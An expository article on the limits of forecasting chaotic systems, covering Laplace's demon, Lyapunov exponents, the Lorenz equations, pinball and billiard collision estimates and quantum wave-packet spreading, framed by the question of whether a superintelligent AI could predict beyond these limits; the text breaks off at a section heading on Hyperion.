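# Limits of Prediction in Chaotic Physical Systems, and Whether a Superintelligent AI Could Overcome Them

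## What did Laplace claim, and why does determinism not guarantee prediction?

A chaotic system is a physical system that obeys fixed laws but whose exact behaviour nobody can forecast beyond a certain time. Examples include a ball bouncing among round bumpers, the weather and, over very long periods, the planets. Every measurement has some small error, and in a chaotic system that error grows, on average, by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Even a nearly perfect forecast therefore eventually becomes no better than a guess. Scientists noticed this effect in the nineteenth century, but the word "chaotic" has been used for it only since 1971.

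Chaos has entered debates about artificial intelligence through the idea of superintelligence, a hypothetical system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power that still obeys physical law. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observed that people often assume such a system's power would be practically unbounded. They attributed this assumption partly to an old view that anyone clever enough could, in principle, predict the world. The best-known statement of that view comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

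### Laplace's intelligence

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) expanded a lecture he had given at the École Normale in 1795. He began from the principle of sufficient reason, the axiom that nothing occurs without a cause that produces it. He concluded that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse this information. A single formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

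Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted the outcome as a success and generalised boldly from it, saying that the same regularity doubtless exists in all phenomena. In his view, a single molecule of air follows a curve as strictly regulated as a planet's orbit, and the two look different only because of our ignorance.

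Laplace thought the human mind would approach the demon's intelligence but always remain "infinitely removed" from it. The passage comes near the front of a book about probability, and it helps explain why we need the subject. If every event has a sufficient cause, then "chance" is a name for causes we do not know, and a probability depends partly on our knowledge and partly on our ignorance.

The demon's feat has four requirements. Laplace states or implies the first three, and philosophers have since spelled out the fourth.

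- Exact laws. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, notes that the laws must hold at all places and times. Some philosophers, Nancy Cartwright and Bas van Fraassen among them, deny that there are any laws of this kind.
- The exact state. The demon needs the position and velocity of everything, and the values themselves must be perfectly sharp. If nature left them vague, there would be nothing exact to know.
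- Unlimited calculation. Whether any machine inside the universe could do the sums is a separate question from whether the sums have an answer.
- Nothing left outside the model. Hoefer's example is a woman who stays out on a clear night because a blue star, Sirius, catches her eye. A month earlier that light was still far outside the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have settled what she did. To fix events one month ahead, the description has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius, and to fix the whole future it has to cover all of space. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that even then one needs a clause saying "and nothing else".

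Real forecasters fall short of every one of the demon's requirements. Heninger and Johnson list sources of small errors that match those requirements fairly closely: scientists have tested their theories only under certain conditions, instruments have finite precision, algorithms make numerical errors, and no laboratory shuts out every external force. In much of engineering, these errors don't matter. A bridge designed with a slightly wrong value for gravity will still stand. Small errors also mattered little in predicting Laplace's comet, but his generalisation runs into trouble because they do matter in many other systems.

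### The same state and a similar state

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It would be true or false even if nobody existed to make forecasts. A system is predictable if someone with limited knowledge can work out its later state to a stated accuracy. Laplace's passage conflates determinism with predictability, and Karl Popper defined one in terms of the other as late as 1982.

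Hoefer argues that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for humans and other finite agents. A world can be deterministic even if no one inside it can predict what will happen. Prediction is also possible without determinism. If a roulette wheel ran on pure chance, nothing would determine the result of any single spin, but the casino could still predict its yearly takings quite closely.

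Determinism guarantees that the same state always leads to the same future. But a forecaster has only a measured state that is close to the true one, so prediction also requires that *similar* states lead to similar futures. Determinism does not guarantee this, and a set of deterministic laws can violate it almost everywhere. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell recognized this gap in the 1870s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) recounts that he described cases in which like antecedents do not have like consequences.

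Chaos occurs in a large class of systems where the second principle fails. The underlying equations are deterministic, so unlike a random process, a chaotic one can continue in only one way from a given starting state. Running a chaotic calculation twice with the same program, machine and starting digits gives results that are identical to the last digit. Chaotic motion looks random to an observer who records the state only roughly, because two different starting states can fit the same description and then evolve differently.

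### How fast errors grow

The state of a system is the full set of values that describes it at one moment. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A gas's state consists of the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists treat each possible state as a point in an abstract space with one dimension for each number. As the system changes, the point moves, and the path it traces is a trajectory. In a deterministic system only one trajectory runs through each point, so trajectories never cross, but they can start very close together and move far apart.

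Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion in which almost all tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially, that is, by the same factor on average in each unit of time. Exponential growth of errors does not by itself make a system hard to predict. If you start from 0.5 and repeatedly multiply by 1.1, any error in the starting value grows exponentially but stays the same fraction of the result, so forecasting is easy. In a bounded system, trajectories cannot keep moving apart indefinitely. They separate until they reach the edge of the available space and then fold back, so states that began close together end up scattered among states that began far away. Many mathematicians regard this stretching and folding as the essential feature of chaos, although they have not agreed on a single definition, and every proposed definition has counterexamples.

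The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures the stretching. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two trajectories start a small distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t the distance is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718. When λ is positive, small differences grow, and scientists most commonly use a positive λ as their test for chaos. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The error doubles a little faster than that, in about 0.69 Lyapunov times.

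The limit on forecasting follows in two lines. Let δ₀ be the error in the initial measurement, and let Δ be the tolerance, the largest error at which the forecast is still of use. The prediction horizon T is the time at which the one has grown into the other:

δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ

Divide both sides by δ₀, take natural logarithms and divide by λ:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of Δ/δ₀, the ratio of the tolerated error to the initial error, and most of what chaos implies for forecasting follows from this. If a new instrument cuts δ₀ to a tenth, the logarithm rises by ln 10 and the horizon extends by about 2.3 Lyapunov times. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, however hard it is to achieve. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Raising the tolerance Δ tenfold also adds only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, because it changes the ratio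 by the same factor.

Small errors grow much more slowly in a regular system, such as a ball rolling without friction on a plain rectangular table. If we flip the table over like a page at each cushion and let the ball carry straight on, its zigzag path unfolds into a straight line. Two shots from the same spot with slightly different aims become two straight lines from one point, so the gap between them grows only in proportion to the distance travelled. The mathematician Corinna Ulcigrai, interviewed in *Chaos on the billiard table* (Freiberger, 2014), speaks of "a kind of slow chaos" on straight-sided tables, though it isn't chaos by the definition used here, because λ is zero. If the table's walls bulge inwards, small differences in aim grow much faster.

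The table below compares a chaotic system whose Lyapunov time is one day with a regular system whose error grows each day by its original size. The figures are calculated from the two growth laws.

| Initial error as a share of the tolerance | Horizon, chaotic system | Horizon, regular system |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 days | 9 days |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 days | about 2.7 years |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 days | about 2,700 years |
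| 1/1,000,000,000 | 20.7 days | about 2.7 million years |

For the regular system, a thousand times more precision extends the forecast roughly a thousandfold, and Laplace's faith in progress looks reasonable. For the chaotic one, the same improvement adds only a week. Doubling the horizon in a chaotic system requires squaring the ratio of tolerance to error, so each doubling is far harder than the last. A cleverer forecaster can reduce the initial error δ₀ through better instruments and better inference from the data, but cannot change the exponent λ, which is a property of the system and sets how fast its trajectories separate.

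The formula applies while the error is small, because two states in a bounded system can get only so far apart. Also, λ is an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 in successive steps. The error grows 32-fold overall, an average factor of 2 per step, but shrinks on the third. Real chaotic systems have stretches where errors shrink, and a forecaster who knows where they are can do much better there than the average suggests. This is one reason the entry calls it a myth that chaotic systems are simply unpredictable, when they are often very predictable within the horizon.

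A more serious worry is that λ strictly describes infinitesimal errors, while actual errors are finite. Lorenz argued in 1969 that in flows with many scales of motion, smaller errors may grow faster. If so, even the logarithmic gains would eventually stop.

### Losing one digit at a time

The doubling map is probably the simplest system that behaves this way. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part if the result is 1 or more, and then repeats the process with the new number. Doubling is the stretching, and dropping the whole part brings the number back between 0 and 1.

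From a starting value of 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. From 0.301, it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528, 0.056. The gap begins at 0.001 and doubles at each step. For five or six steps, the second sequence approximates the first fairly well. By the eighth, the two numbers are near opposite ends of the range.

Binary notation shows why. In binary, the first digit after the point is 0 if the number is in the lower half of the range and 1 if it is in the upper half. Multiplying by two moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The first digit crosses the point, and the rule removes it, so 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001, then 0.11001. Each step only brings the next digit of the starting number into first place. The thirty-first digit, which initially made a difference of less than a billionth, therefore determines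 which half of the range the number is in after thirty steps.

Suppose an observer knows the first 30 binary digits of x, which gives its value to about one part in a billion. Each step uses up one digit. After 29 steps one digit remains, enough to tell only whether the number is in the upper or lower half of the range. After 30 steps the observer knows nothing about where the number is. The horizon formula gives the same result. Errors double at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With an initial error of 1/2³⁰ and a tolerance equal to the whole range, T is 30 steps. An instrument a thousand times more precise would supply about ten more digits, and so allow about ten more steps of prediction.

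Digital computers have the same limit. A computer that stores a number in binary uses a fixed number of digits, and each doubling brings in a zero from the right. After as many doublings as there were digits, the result is exactly 0 and stays there.

The map also shows how a deterministic rule can produce results that look random. If we write down "lower" or "upper" at each step, the record has the statistics of a fair coin for almost every starting number. One exception is one third, which goes to two thirds and back again forever. Such exceptions are unstable, so the slightest error in the starting value leads away from them.

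### Poincaré and Lorenz

Laplace's picture first ran into difficulty in astronomy, the science he had taken as his model. Newton's laws give a neat solution for two bodies attracting each other, but not for three. A mathematical competition held in the name of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway in the 1880s included the three-body problem. The standard method was to find conserved quantities, which, like energy, stay constant throughout the motion, and use them to solve the equations. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré won the prize by showing that further conserved quantities of the required kind do not exist. According to Mainieri, in *A brief history of chaos*, he neither solved the problem as posed nor proved it insoluble. His geometrical methods for studying whole families of trajectories proved more valuable than a solution would have been.

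The Finnish-born mathematician Karl Sundman later solved the three-body problem with a series that gives the bodies' positions at all times, which is close to what Laplace meant by a formula. Nobody uses it, because it converges so slowly that a numerical answer would take an impractical number of terms.

Poincaré stated the general point in *Science and Method* (1908). Even if the laws of nature held no more secrets, he wrote, we could know the initial situation only approximately. Often that is enough, because an approximate beginning leads to an approximately correct end. But small differences at the start may produce very large ones later, and then "Prediction becomes impossible, and we have the fortuitous phenomenon." In his example from meteorology, an error of a tenth of a degree in the observations can make the place where a cyclone comes ashore seem a matter of chance.

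This had little effect on weather forecasting until Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the effect by accident. He wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather, so he typed in numbers from an earlier printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored .506127 but the printout showed .506, and Lorenz assumed the difference would not matter. When he returned an hour later, the new simulation had begun to diverge from the old one, and within a few simulated months the two bore no resemblance. He first suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the cause was the rounded numbers.

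Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, then looked for the simplest equations that would do the same. He found them in a model of convection, the overturning of a layer of fluid heated from below:

X′ = −σX + σY

Y′ = −XZ + rX − Y

Z′ = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the overturning, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The primes denote rates of change. With σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, the computed flow oscillated around one steady circulation in slowly growing swings until around step 1,650. It then kept reversing direction at irregular intervals, with no sign of repeating.

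The paper's central argument can be made without a computer. A bounded system with finitely many variables must eventually return arbitrarily close to an earlier state. If nearby states stayed close, the system would nearly repeat its past from then on. So if such a system never settles into repetition, nearby states must separate. Suppose the atmosphere's states on two days were so alike that no instrument could tell them apart, but different weather followed. No method of forecasting from those observations could have been right both times.

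Lorenz also found a close relative of the doubling map in his model. He listed the successive peaks of Z and noticed that each peak determined the next almost exactly, through a tent-shaped curve. In an idealised version, a number below one half is doubled, and a number above one half is replaced by twice its distance from 1. Each step doubles any small error, so an error of size ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps.

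Lorenz concluded that no method could forecast the weather beyond some point in the future without exact knowledge of its present state. His evidence that his three equations were unstable came from a finite stretch of computed solution, and he called it strong but not a proof. He did not claim to know where the limit lay for the real atmosphere, and wrote that it could be a few days or a few centuries ahead.

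### Ignorance and chance

The discussion so far has assumed an initial error. The source of that error determines whether the prediction horizon can in principle be extended indefinitely.

Philosophers and statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that is already settled, and learning more removes it. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards lying face down is uncertain only until someone turns the cards over. Aleatory uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) remains however much one knows, because nothing yet settles the outcome. For Laplace, all uncertainty was epistemic. He thought that people had attributed less to chance as knowledge advanced, and that sound philosophy leaves no role for chance at all.

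Heninger and Johnson make the same distinction in different terms. They say that some of the uncertainty that chaos amplifies could be reduced, which would extend forecasts a little, but that some cannot be reduced at all. They name thermal noise and quantum effects as uncertainties that appear at small enough scales. In classical physics, thermal noise is only the motion of molecules that nobody has tracked, and Laplace's demon would know how every one of them moves. Quantum effects are therefore the stronger candidate for aleatory uncertainty.

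Chaos amplifies uncertainty whether it comes from the observer's ignorance or from nature itself. In the doubling map, an observer who knows thirty digits fails at the thirtieth step, whether the thirty-first digit is unread or does not exist yet. If the digit exists, a more precise instrument can read it, though each additional step of prediction requires doubling the precision. If nature has not fixed the digit, no observer, including Laplace's demon, can predict any further.

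## How many collisions of a billiard ball or pinball could anything predict?

When a ball bounces among round obstacles, any error in predicting its path grows much as it does in the doubling map, but faster. Each step of the doubling map multiplies an error by 2, whereas a collision between billiard balls can multiply it by as much as 70. The geometry is simple enough to work out by hand, and several physicists have used it to estimate how many collisions anyone could predict, even with perfect equipment.

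### How a curved surface magnifies an aiming error

Heninger's *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) reduces the game to three round disks near the top of the board, one at each corner of an equilateral triangle. The board is level and frictionless. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

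Suppose the ball heads towards a disk of radius R, slightly off-centre. Draw a line through the disk's centre parallel to the ball's path. The distance between this line and the path is the impact parameter, b. It determines where the ball hits, and so the angle θ between the ball's path and a line pointing straight out from the surface at that spot:

b = R sin θ

Both b and θ are zero for a head-on hit, while b equals R and θ is 90 degrees for a grazing hit.

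Now suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance db, so that the ball follows a path parallel to the intended one. It strikes the disk at a slightly different spot, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The change in angle, dθ, follows from differentiating the first equation:

db = R cos θ dθ

A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so turning the surface by dθ turns the outgoing path by twice as much. The intended path and the actual path were parallel before the bounce, and afterwards there is an angle of 2dθ between them. The ball then has to travel at least L, the gap between two disks, before it hits anything else. By that time the two paths are at least 2L dθ apart, and this distance is the aiming error for the second bounce:

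db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db₀ ≥ (2L/R) db₀

The last step holds because cos θ is at most 1. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so after N bounces the error is at least (2L/R)ᴺ times its original size.

Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes the growth factor 5. If the ball hits the first disk nearly head-on but 1 mm off target, it leaves about 6 degrees off course and reaches the next disk 5 mm off target. A flat wall would have left the error at 1 mm, because parallel paths stay parallel after bouncing off it.

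Suppose the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After eight bounces it is 0.04 mm, still less than the width of a hair. After 12 bounces it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball meant to hit the centre of the next disk misses it. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the game for more than 12 bounces, not even an arbitrarily intelligent player with an arbitrarily precise simulation and launcher. A ball might still bounce among the disks for longer by luck, but no one could arrange this or know about it beforehand.

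The factor of 5 is a minimum. A bounce at 45 degrees multiplies the error by about 7, because the 5 is divided by the cosine of the angle. Heninger also leaves out any error in the ball's velocity and the distance db that already separated the two paths when they reached the disk. Including that distance makes the growth factor 1 + 2L/R, or 6.

Pierre Gaspard, a physicist, and Stuart Rice, a chemist, first analysed the three-disk arrangement in detail. About three decades later, Christian used it in *Chaotic scattering* to measure how much extra precision helps. Christian fired rays at three disks and recorded which of the three gaps each ray escaped through. In one example, changing the launch angle by 0.001 degrees sent the ray along a completely different path.

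He then launched about a million rays and measured what share had an uncertain exit, meaning that shifting the launch by ε could change which gap the ray left through. This share falls slowly as ε shrinks, because the boundaries between outcomes have stripes within stripes at every scale. It is proportional to ε^(2−D), where D is a number between 1 and 2 that describes how intricate the boundaries are. If the boundaries were smooth lines, D would be 1, and halving ε would halve the share. With gaps of 0.05 disk radii, D was about 1.92, so making the launch a million times more precise cuts the share only to about a third. With gaps of 0.13 radii, D was about 1.81, and the same improvement cuts the share to about a fourteenth.

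### Whether an atom's width is the limit

Heninger starts from the width of an atom because he takes it to be a limit set by quantum mechanics. His argument rests on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which an object cannot have both a sharply defined position and a sharply defined velocity. If Δx is the spread in position and Δv the spread in velocity, then for an object of mass m

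Δx Δv ≥ ħ/(2m)

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. The mass is on the bottom of the fraction, so heavy objects can come much closer to having an exact position and velocity than light ones can.

For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the formula gives a spread in velocity of nearly 600 km per second, so quantum effects matter a great deal. But a pinball weighs about 80 g, almost 10²⁹ times as much as an electron. If its position is fixed to within an atom's width, the spread in its velocity can be as small as 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At that speed, the ball would take nearly half a million years to drift by the width of one atom. Quantum mechanics therefore allows a player to place a pinball far more precisely than Heninger assumes.

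Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, give a formula for the actual limit. They are physicists at the University of California, Davis, and they wanted to know whether the randomness in everyday events comes from quantum mechanics. In their formula, a ball of mass m moves at speed v and travels a distance l before its next collision. If its position has a spread a, the uncertainty in the impact parameter is

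Δb = √2 (a + ħl/(2amv))

The first term in the brackets is the spread in position at the start. The second is the sideways drift during the flight, which comes from the spread in velocity. Reducing a shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so past a certain point a more exact starting position makes the forecast worse. The best compromise is a = √(ħl/(2mv)), and the uncertainty is then

Δb = 2√(ħl/(mv))

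For an 80 g pinball moving at 1 metre per second across a gap of 5 cm, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, roughly a hundredth of the width of a proton. The error grows to the radius of a disk in about 22 bounces if each bounce multiplies it by 5, or about 19 if each multiplies it by 6.

Heninger's figure of 12 is therefore lower than what physics allows. An atom's width may still be a fair guess at the limit of engineering, since the ball and disks are made of atoms and nobody can machine a surface smoother than that. Heninger says the errors in making and launching a real ball are much larger. His wider conclusion also holds, because the quantum limit is about six million times smaller than an atom but allows only about ten more bounces.

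The count depends more on the geometry than on the choice of starting error. Heninger treats the ball as a point, but a standard pinball is about 27 mm across, so its centre never gets closer than 13.5 mm to the edge of a disk. The centre therefore moves like a point among larger disks, with a radius of 33.5 mm and gaps of only 23 mm. By the rule 1 + 2L/R, the error then grows by a factor of about 2.4 per bounce. Successive bounces also add to the angle between the paths, which raises the factor to about 3. On these figures, the quantum limit comes after roughly 30 to 40 bounces. On a real table, the slope, the friction and the bumpers that kick the ball make the limit come sooner.

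### Billiard balls, bumper cars and molecules

Billiard balls travel much further between collisions than Heninger's pinball does, in proportion to their size, so their errors grow faster. Albrecht and Phillips treat the balls as a kind of gas, in which each ball of radius r travels an average distance l between collisions. The uncertainty after n collisions is

Δbₙ = Δb (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ

They set this equal to r, at which point it becomes uncertain which ball takes part in the next collision. Solving for n gives the number of collisions before quantum uncertainty takes over:

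n = ln(r/Δb) / ln(1 + 2l/r)

This is the horizon formula with collisions in place of time. Albrecht and Phillips applied it to four systems. The growth factors in the table below follow from their values of r and l.

| System | Radius | Distance between collisions | Growth per collision | Quantum uncertainty at first collision | Collisions before it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 1 m | 2 m | 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 25 |
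| Billiards | 2.9 cm | 1 m | 70 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.30 nm | 0.54 nm | 4.6 | 0.13 nm | 0.6 |
| Air | 0.16 nm | 340 nm | about 4,250 | 2.9 nm | −0.3 |

The tiny quantum uncertainty in a billiard ball's position grows as large as the ball after eight collisions. Bumper cars stay predictable for more collisions because they are heavy and travel only twice their own radius between collisions.

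A result below 1 means that quantum uncertainty is already important at the first collision, so the formula no longer applies. In air, by the time a molecule meets another, the uncertainty in its path is about 18 times its radius, so whether it will hit that molecule, or a different one, is not determined. Albrecht and Phillips infer that all the randomness in air and water is quantum in origin.

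Their figure for billiards is probably somewhat low. The factor 1 + 2l/r applies to a point bouncing off a fixed disk, as in Heninger's game, but billiard balls are all the same size and recoil. When two of them touch, their centres are 2r apart, and the struck ball moves off along the line joining their centres. An aiming error of db turns that line by about db/2r, and the struck ball's path turns by the same angle, not twice that angle. Over a distance l, the error therefore grows by a factor of l/2r, which is about 17 for the values in the table.

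The University of Liverpool's *Newton's Snooker Challenge* and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's wiki page *Billiards*, both teaching materials, derive this smaller factor. With a factor of 17, the quantum limit for billiards rises from 8 collisions to about 12. Albrecht and Phillips cite a 1967 paper in which D. J. Raymond obtained a similar result for billiards. Guernsey Donkey's *An Uncertain Future* reports his answer as about 11, between those two limits.

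The next table shows how many collisions can be predicted at each level of precision. The first column of results uses Albrecht and Phillips's growth factor for billiards, the second uses the smaller factor for struck balls, and the third uses Heninger's pinball. In each case the forecast fails when the error reaches the radius of the ball or disk.

| Error in the starting position | Billiards, growth 70 | Billiards, growth 17 | Pinball, growth 5 |
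|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| Quantum minimum (a few times 10⁻¹⁷ m) | 8.0 | 11.9 | 21.6 |

A value of 2.4 means the forecast is good for two collisions and fails before the third. With a growth factor of 70, improving precision two-million-fold, from an atom's width to the quantum minimum, adds between three and four collisions. No forecast in the table reaches 25 collisions.

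### The gravity of a bystander

The errors considered so far are in the ball's own position and velocity. A forecaster also has to know every force acting on the ball, and gravity is especially hard to account for because nothing can shield the ball from it. In his 1978 paper *Regular and Irregular Motion*, the physicist Michael Berry estimated how soon the gravity of distant objects would matter.

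His estimates became widely known through Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, in a passage quoted in Anecdote's *The billiard ball example*. According to Taleb, computing a billiard ball's ninth impact requires accounting for the gravitational pull of someone standing beside the table. By the fifty-sixth, the calculation must include every elementary particle in the universe, even an electron 10 billion light-years away.

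The second half of this account puts Berry's electron in the wrong calculation. A commenter on the Anecdote post traced the electron to the pages where Berry discusses a fluid of hard spheres, a simple model of colliding molecules. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* also separates the two calculations. It reports that uncertainty about a single electron makes a system of molecules unpredictable after about 60 collisions, while people walking around a billiard table begin to matter after six or seven. A course note by Hammett, at the Princeton laboratory, also gives about 60 collisions for air molecules and an electron at the edge of the universe, and credits the figure to an exercise in a textbook by T. Padmanabhan.

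With Albrecht and Phillips's values, a molecule in air collides about once every nanosecond, so the electron's influence would become important after sixty collisions, in less than a tenth of a microsecond. No billiard shot comes near 56 collisions. In both settings, quantum uncertainty spoils the forecast before the electron could, after about 8 to 12 collisions in billiards and at the first collision in air. Berry's electron is better read as a measure of how strongly collisions amplify a disturbance in classical physics.

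The bystander's effect is easier to check. The University of Liverpool's problem sheet describes a snooker referee who weighs 100 kg and a cue ball that takes one second to reach the first of a line of balls. The referee's gravity shifts the cue ball by about 10⁻⁸ m. The balls have a radius of 1 cm and lie 1 m apart, so the error grows fiftyfold at each collision. On these figures, a ball misses its target at about the fifth collision, and continuing the calculation to the seventh would give an error of around 100 metres.

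In PPPL's version, a friend of the same weight stands 10 metres from the table, and the answer is five bounces. The calculation mistakenly uses a shift of 3 nanometres for the first ball, whereas Newton's law of gravity gives about 0.03 nanometres. Correcting this makes the disturbance nearly a hundred times smaller but raises the answer only to six bounces.

A computer simulation in Rhett Allain's *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?* seems to contradict Berry. Allain modelled a chain of nine balls without friction or rolling, with a 68 kg person just 4 cm from the cue ball. The person's gravity moved the last ball by only 0.019 mm, and it still got hit. A person ten times heavier moved it by 0.17 mm. Allain suggested that Berry might have been wrong, but also that a different arrangement of balls might give a different result.

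Allain's own figures suggest that the arrangement of the balls is the reason. He measured how precisely the player must strike the cue ball for each ball in the chain to hit the next. The range of sideways speeds that worked was about 0.16 metres per second for the first ball to hit the second, 0.08 for the second to hit the third, and 0.06 for the third to hit the fourth. The margin for error therefore shrank by a factor of 2 and then about 1.3, compared with 17 or more for balls a metre apart. If the rest of the chain behaved similarly, nine collisions would amplify the person's pull by a few hundred times at most, far too little to make a ball miss.

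The growth factor for struck balls, l/2r, is the gap between balls divided by a ball's diameter. If the gaps are smaller than one diameter, the factor is less than 1 and errors shrink from one collision to the next. A contributor to PHYS-L, a mailing list about physics teaching, used this principle to design trick shots with lines of closely spaced balls, which look much harder to play than they are. He later learned that physicists had derived the same condition for atoms in crystals, where a row of atoms can carry an impact from one face of the crystal to the other. Berry's estimate of six to nine collisions therefore applies to widely spaced balls.

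### Real tables

The quantum limit has never mattered to any player. Guernsey Donkey points out that irregularities in the table and balls cause far larger errors than quantum mechanics does. If the total error at the start of a shot is about a millimetre and the balls are a metre apart, the error grows so quickly that only about one collision can be predicted.

Real collisions also differ from the idealised ones in these calculations. In textbooks, a ball that hits an identical ball head-on stops. The University of Sydney's *Billiards* describes a film of such a collision in which the first ball kept moving forwards, because it was rolling when it hit and kept its spin. The textbook result would be correct in outer space, where there is no table for the ball to rub against. *Modeling the Effects of Velocity, Spin, Frictional Coefficient, and Impact Angle* (Crown, 2004) analysed how these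 factors change the angle at which resin pool balls deflect. A complete forecast would need to include all of them, each measured with some error.

Friction also makes the game playable. It slows the balls, which also lose energy when they hit each other and the cushions, so most shots end within a few collisions. The next player can then see where the balls have stopped before playing. A frame may contain a hundred collisions, but nobody has to predict more than two or three at once. The opening break is different because it scatters the whole pack, and players do not try to plan where each ball will stop.

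Skill helps a lot over the first few collisions. Dr. Dave Pool Info's *How can physics analysis and understanding help my pool game?* lists rules from physics that players can use at the table. By the 90-degree rule, a cue ball that slides into another ball without spin leaves at a right angle to the path of the ball it struck. By the 30-degree rule, a rolling cue ball's path bends by about 30 degrees when it hits anywhere from roughly a quarter to three quarters of the other ball, so a player can misjudge the contact slightly and still know where the cue ball will go. But the same small error sends the struck ball off line. Players who need accuracy therefore prefer short shots with a single collision, and think as much about where the cue ball will stop as about the ball they are trying to pot.

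## Is there uncertainty that no instrument could remove?

A snooker player who wanted to predict more collisions could reduce several kinds of error. A better camera would locate the balls more exactly. The referee's gravity shifts the cue ball, but the player could weigh the referee and include his pull in the calculation. If the textbook law of collisions leaves out spin and friction, experiments can supply a better one. Classical physics sets no minimum for any of these errors, although even large reductions extend the forecast only a little.

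Heat is harder to deal with, because air molecules strike the ball from all sides and the atoms in its surface vibrate. In classical physics this uncertainty is epistemic, but nobody could track all that motion in practice. Sunlight is worse, because no signal travels faster than light, so no detector can warn of a photon (a particle of light) before it arrives. By Albrecht and Phillips's figures for air, quantum uncertainty is already larger than a molecule at the first collision. If quantum uncertainty is irreducible, then much of thermal noise is too.

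### How a wave packet spreads

Quantum mechanics describes an object by a wave function, which has a value at every place where the object might be. The square of the wave function's size at a place gives the probability of finding the object there. If someone has just located the object, its wave function is concentrated in a small region, called a wave packet. A narrow packet is the closest thing in the theory to an object with a definite position and velocity.

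The centre of a narrow packet follows the path that Newton's laws predict. In quantum mechanics the centre's motion depends on the average force across the packet, whereas in classical mechanics it would depend on the force at the centre alone. These two forces agree as long as the force hardly varies across the packet.

Every free wave packet widens, because a spread in velocity turns into a spread in position. Schlosshauer, in *Classicality, the ensemble interpretation, and decoherence*, calculated that an electron's packet the width of an atom grows to about 1,000 km in one second. Heavy objects spread far more slowly. Park, in *Quantum Chaos, Measurement, and the Many Faces of Correspondence*, gives the example of a 1 kg object with the same initial spread, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ years to spread over a metre.

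Chaos removes most of this advantage. It stretches a wave packet at the same exponential rate, λ, at which it separates two classical trajectories. The Ehrenfest time, named after the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, is the time the packet takes to become so wide that the force varies appreciably across it:

t_E ≈ (1/λ) ln(S/ħ)

Here S is the system's action, roughly a typical momentum multiplied by a typical distance. The constant ħ has the same units, so S/ħ is a pure number that measures how large the system is on the quantum scale. This formula is the horizon formula again, with the packet's initial width as the initial error.

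Zurek and Paz write in *Why We Don't Need Quantum Planetary Dynamics* that the corresponding time in a regular system grows as a power of S/ħ, so a large object can follow its classical path for a very long time. In a chaotic system, making S a million times larger adds only about 14 Lyapunov times. Park reports an estimate that a dust mote of 10⁻¹² kg, tossed about in the atmosphere, would reach its Ehrenfest time in minutes.

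In Heninger's pinball example, the packet covers the whole machine one or two bounces beyond his limit of 12, so the calculation gives some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere. Solving the quantum equations exactly would not improve the forecast, because at that stage they yield only probabilities.

### Hyperion

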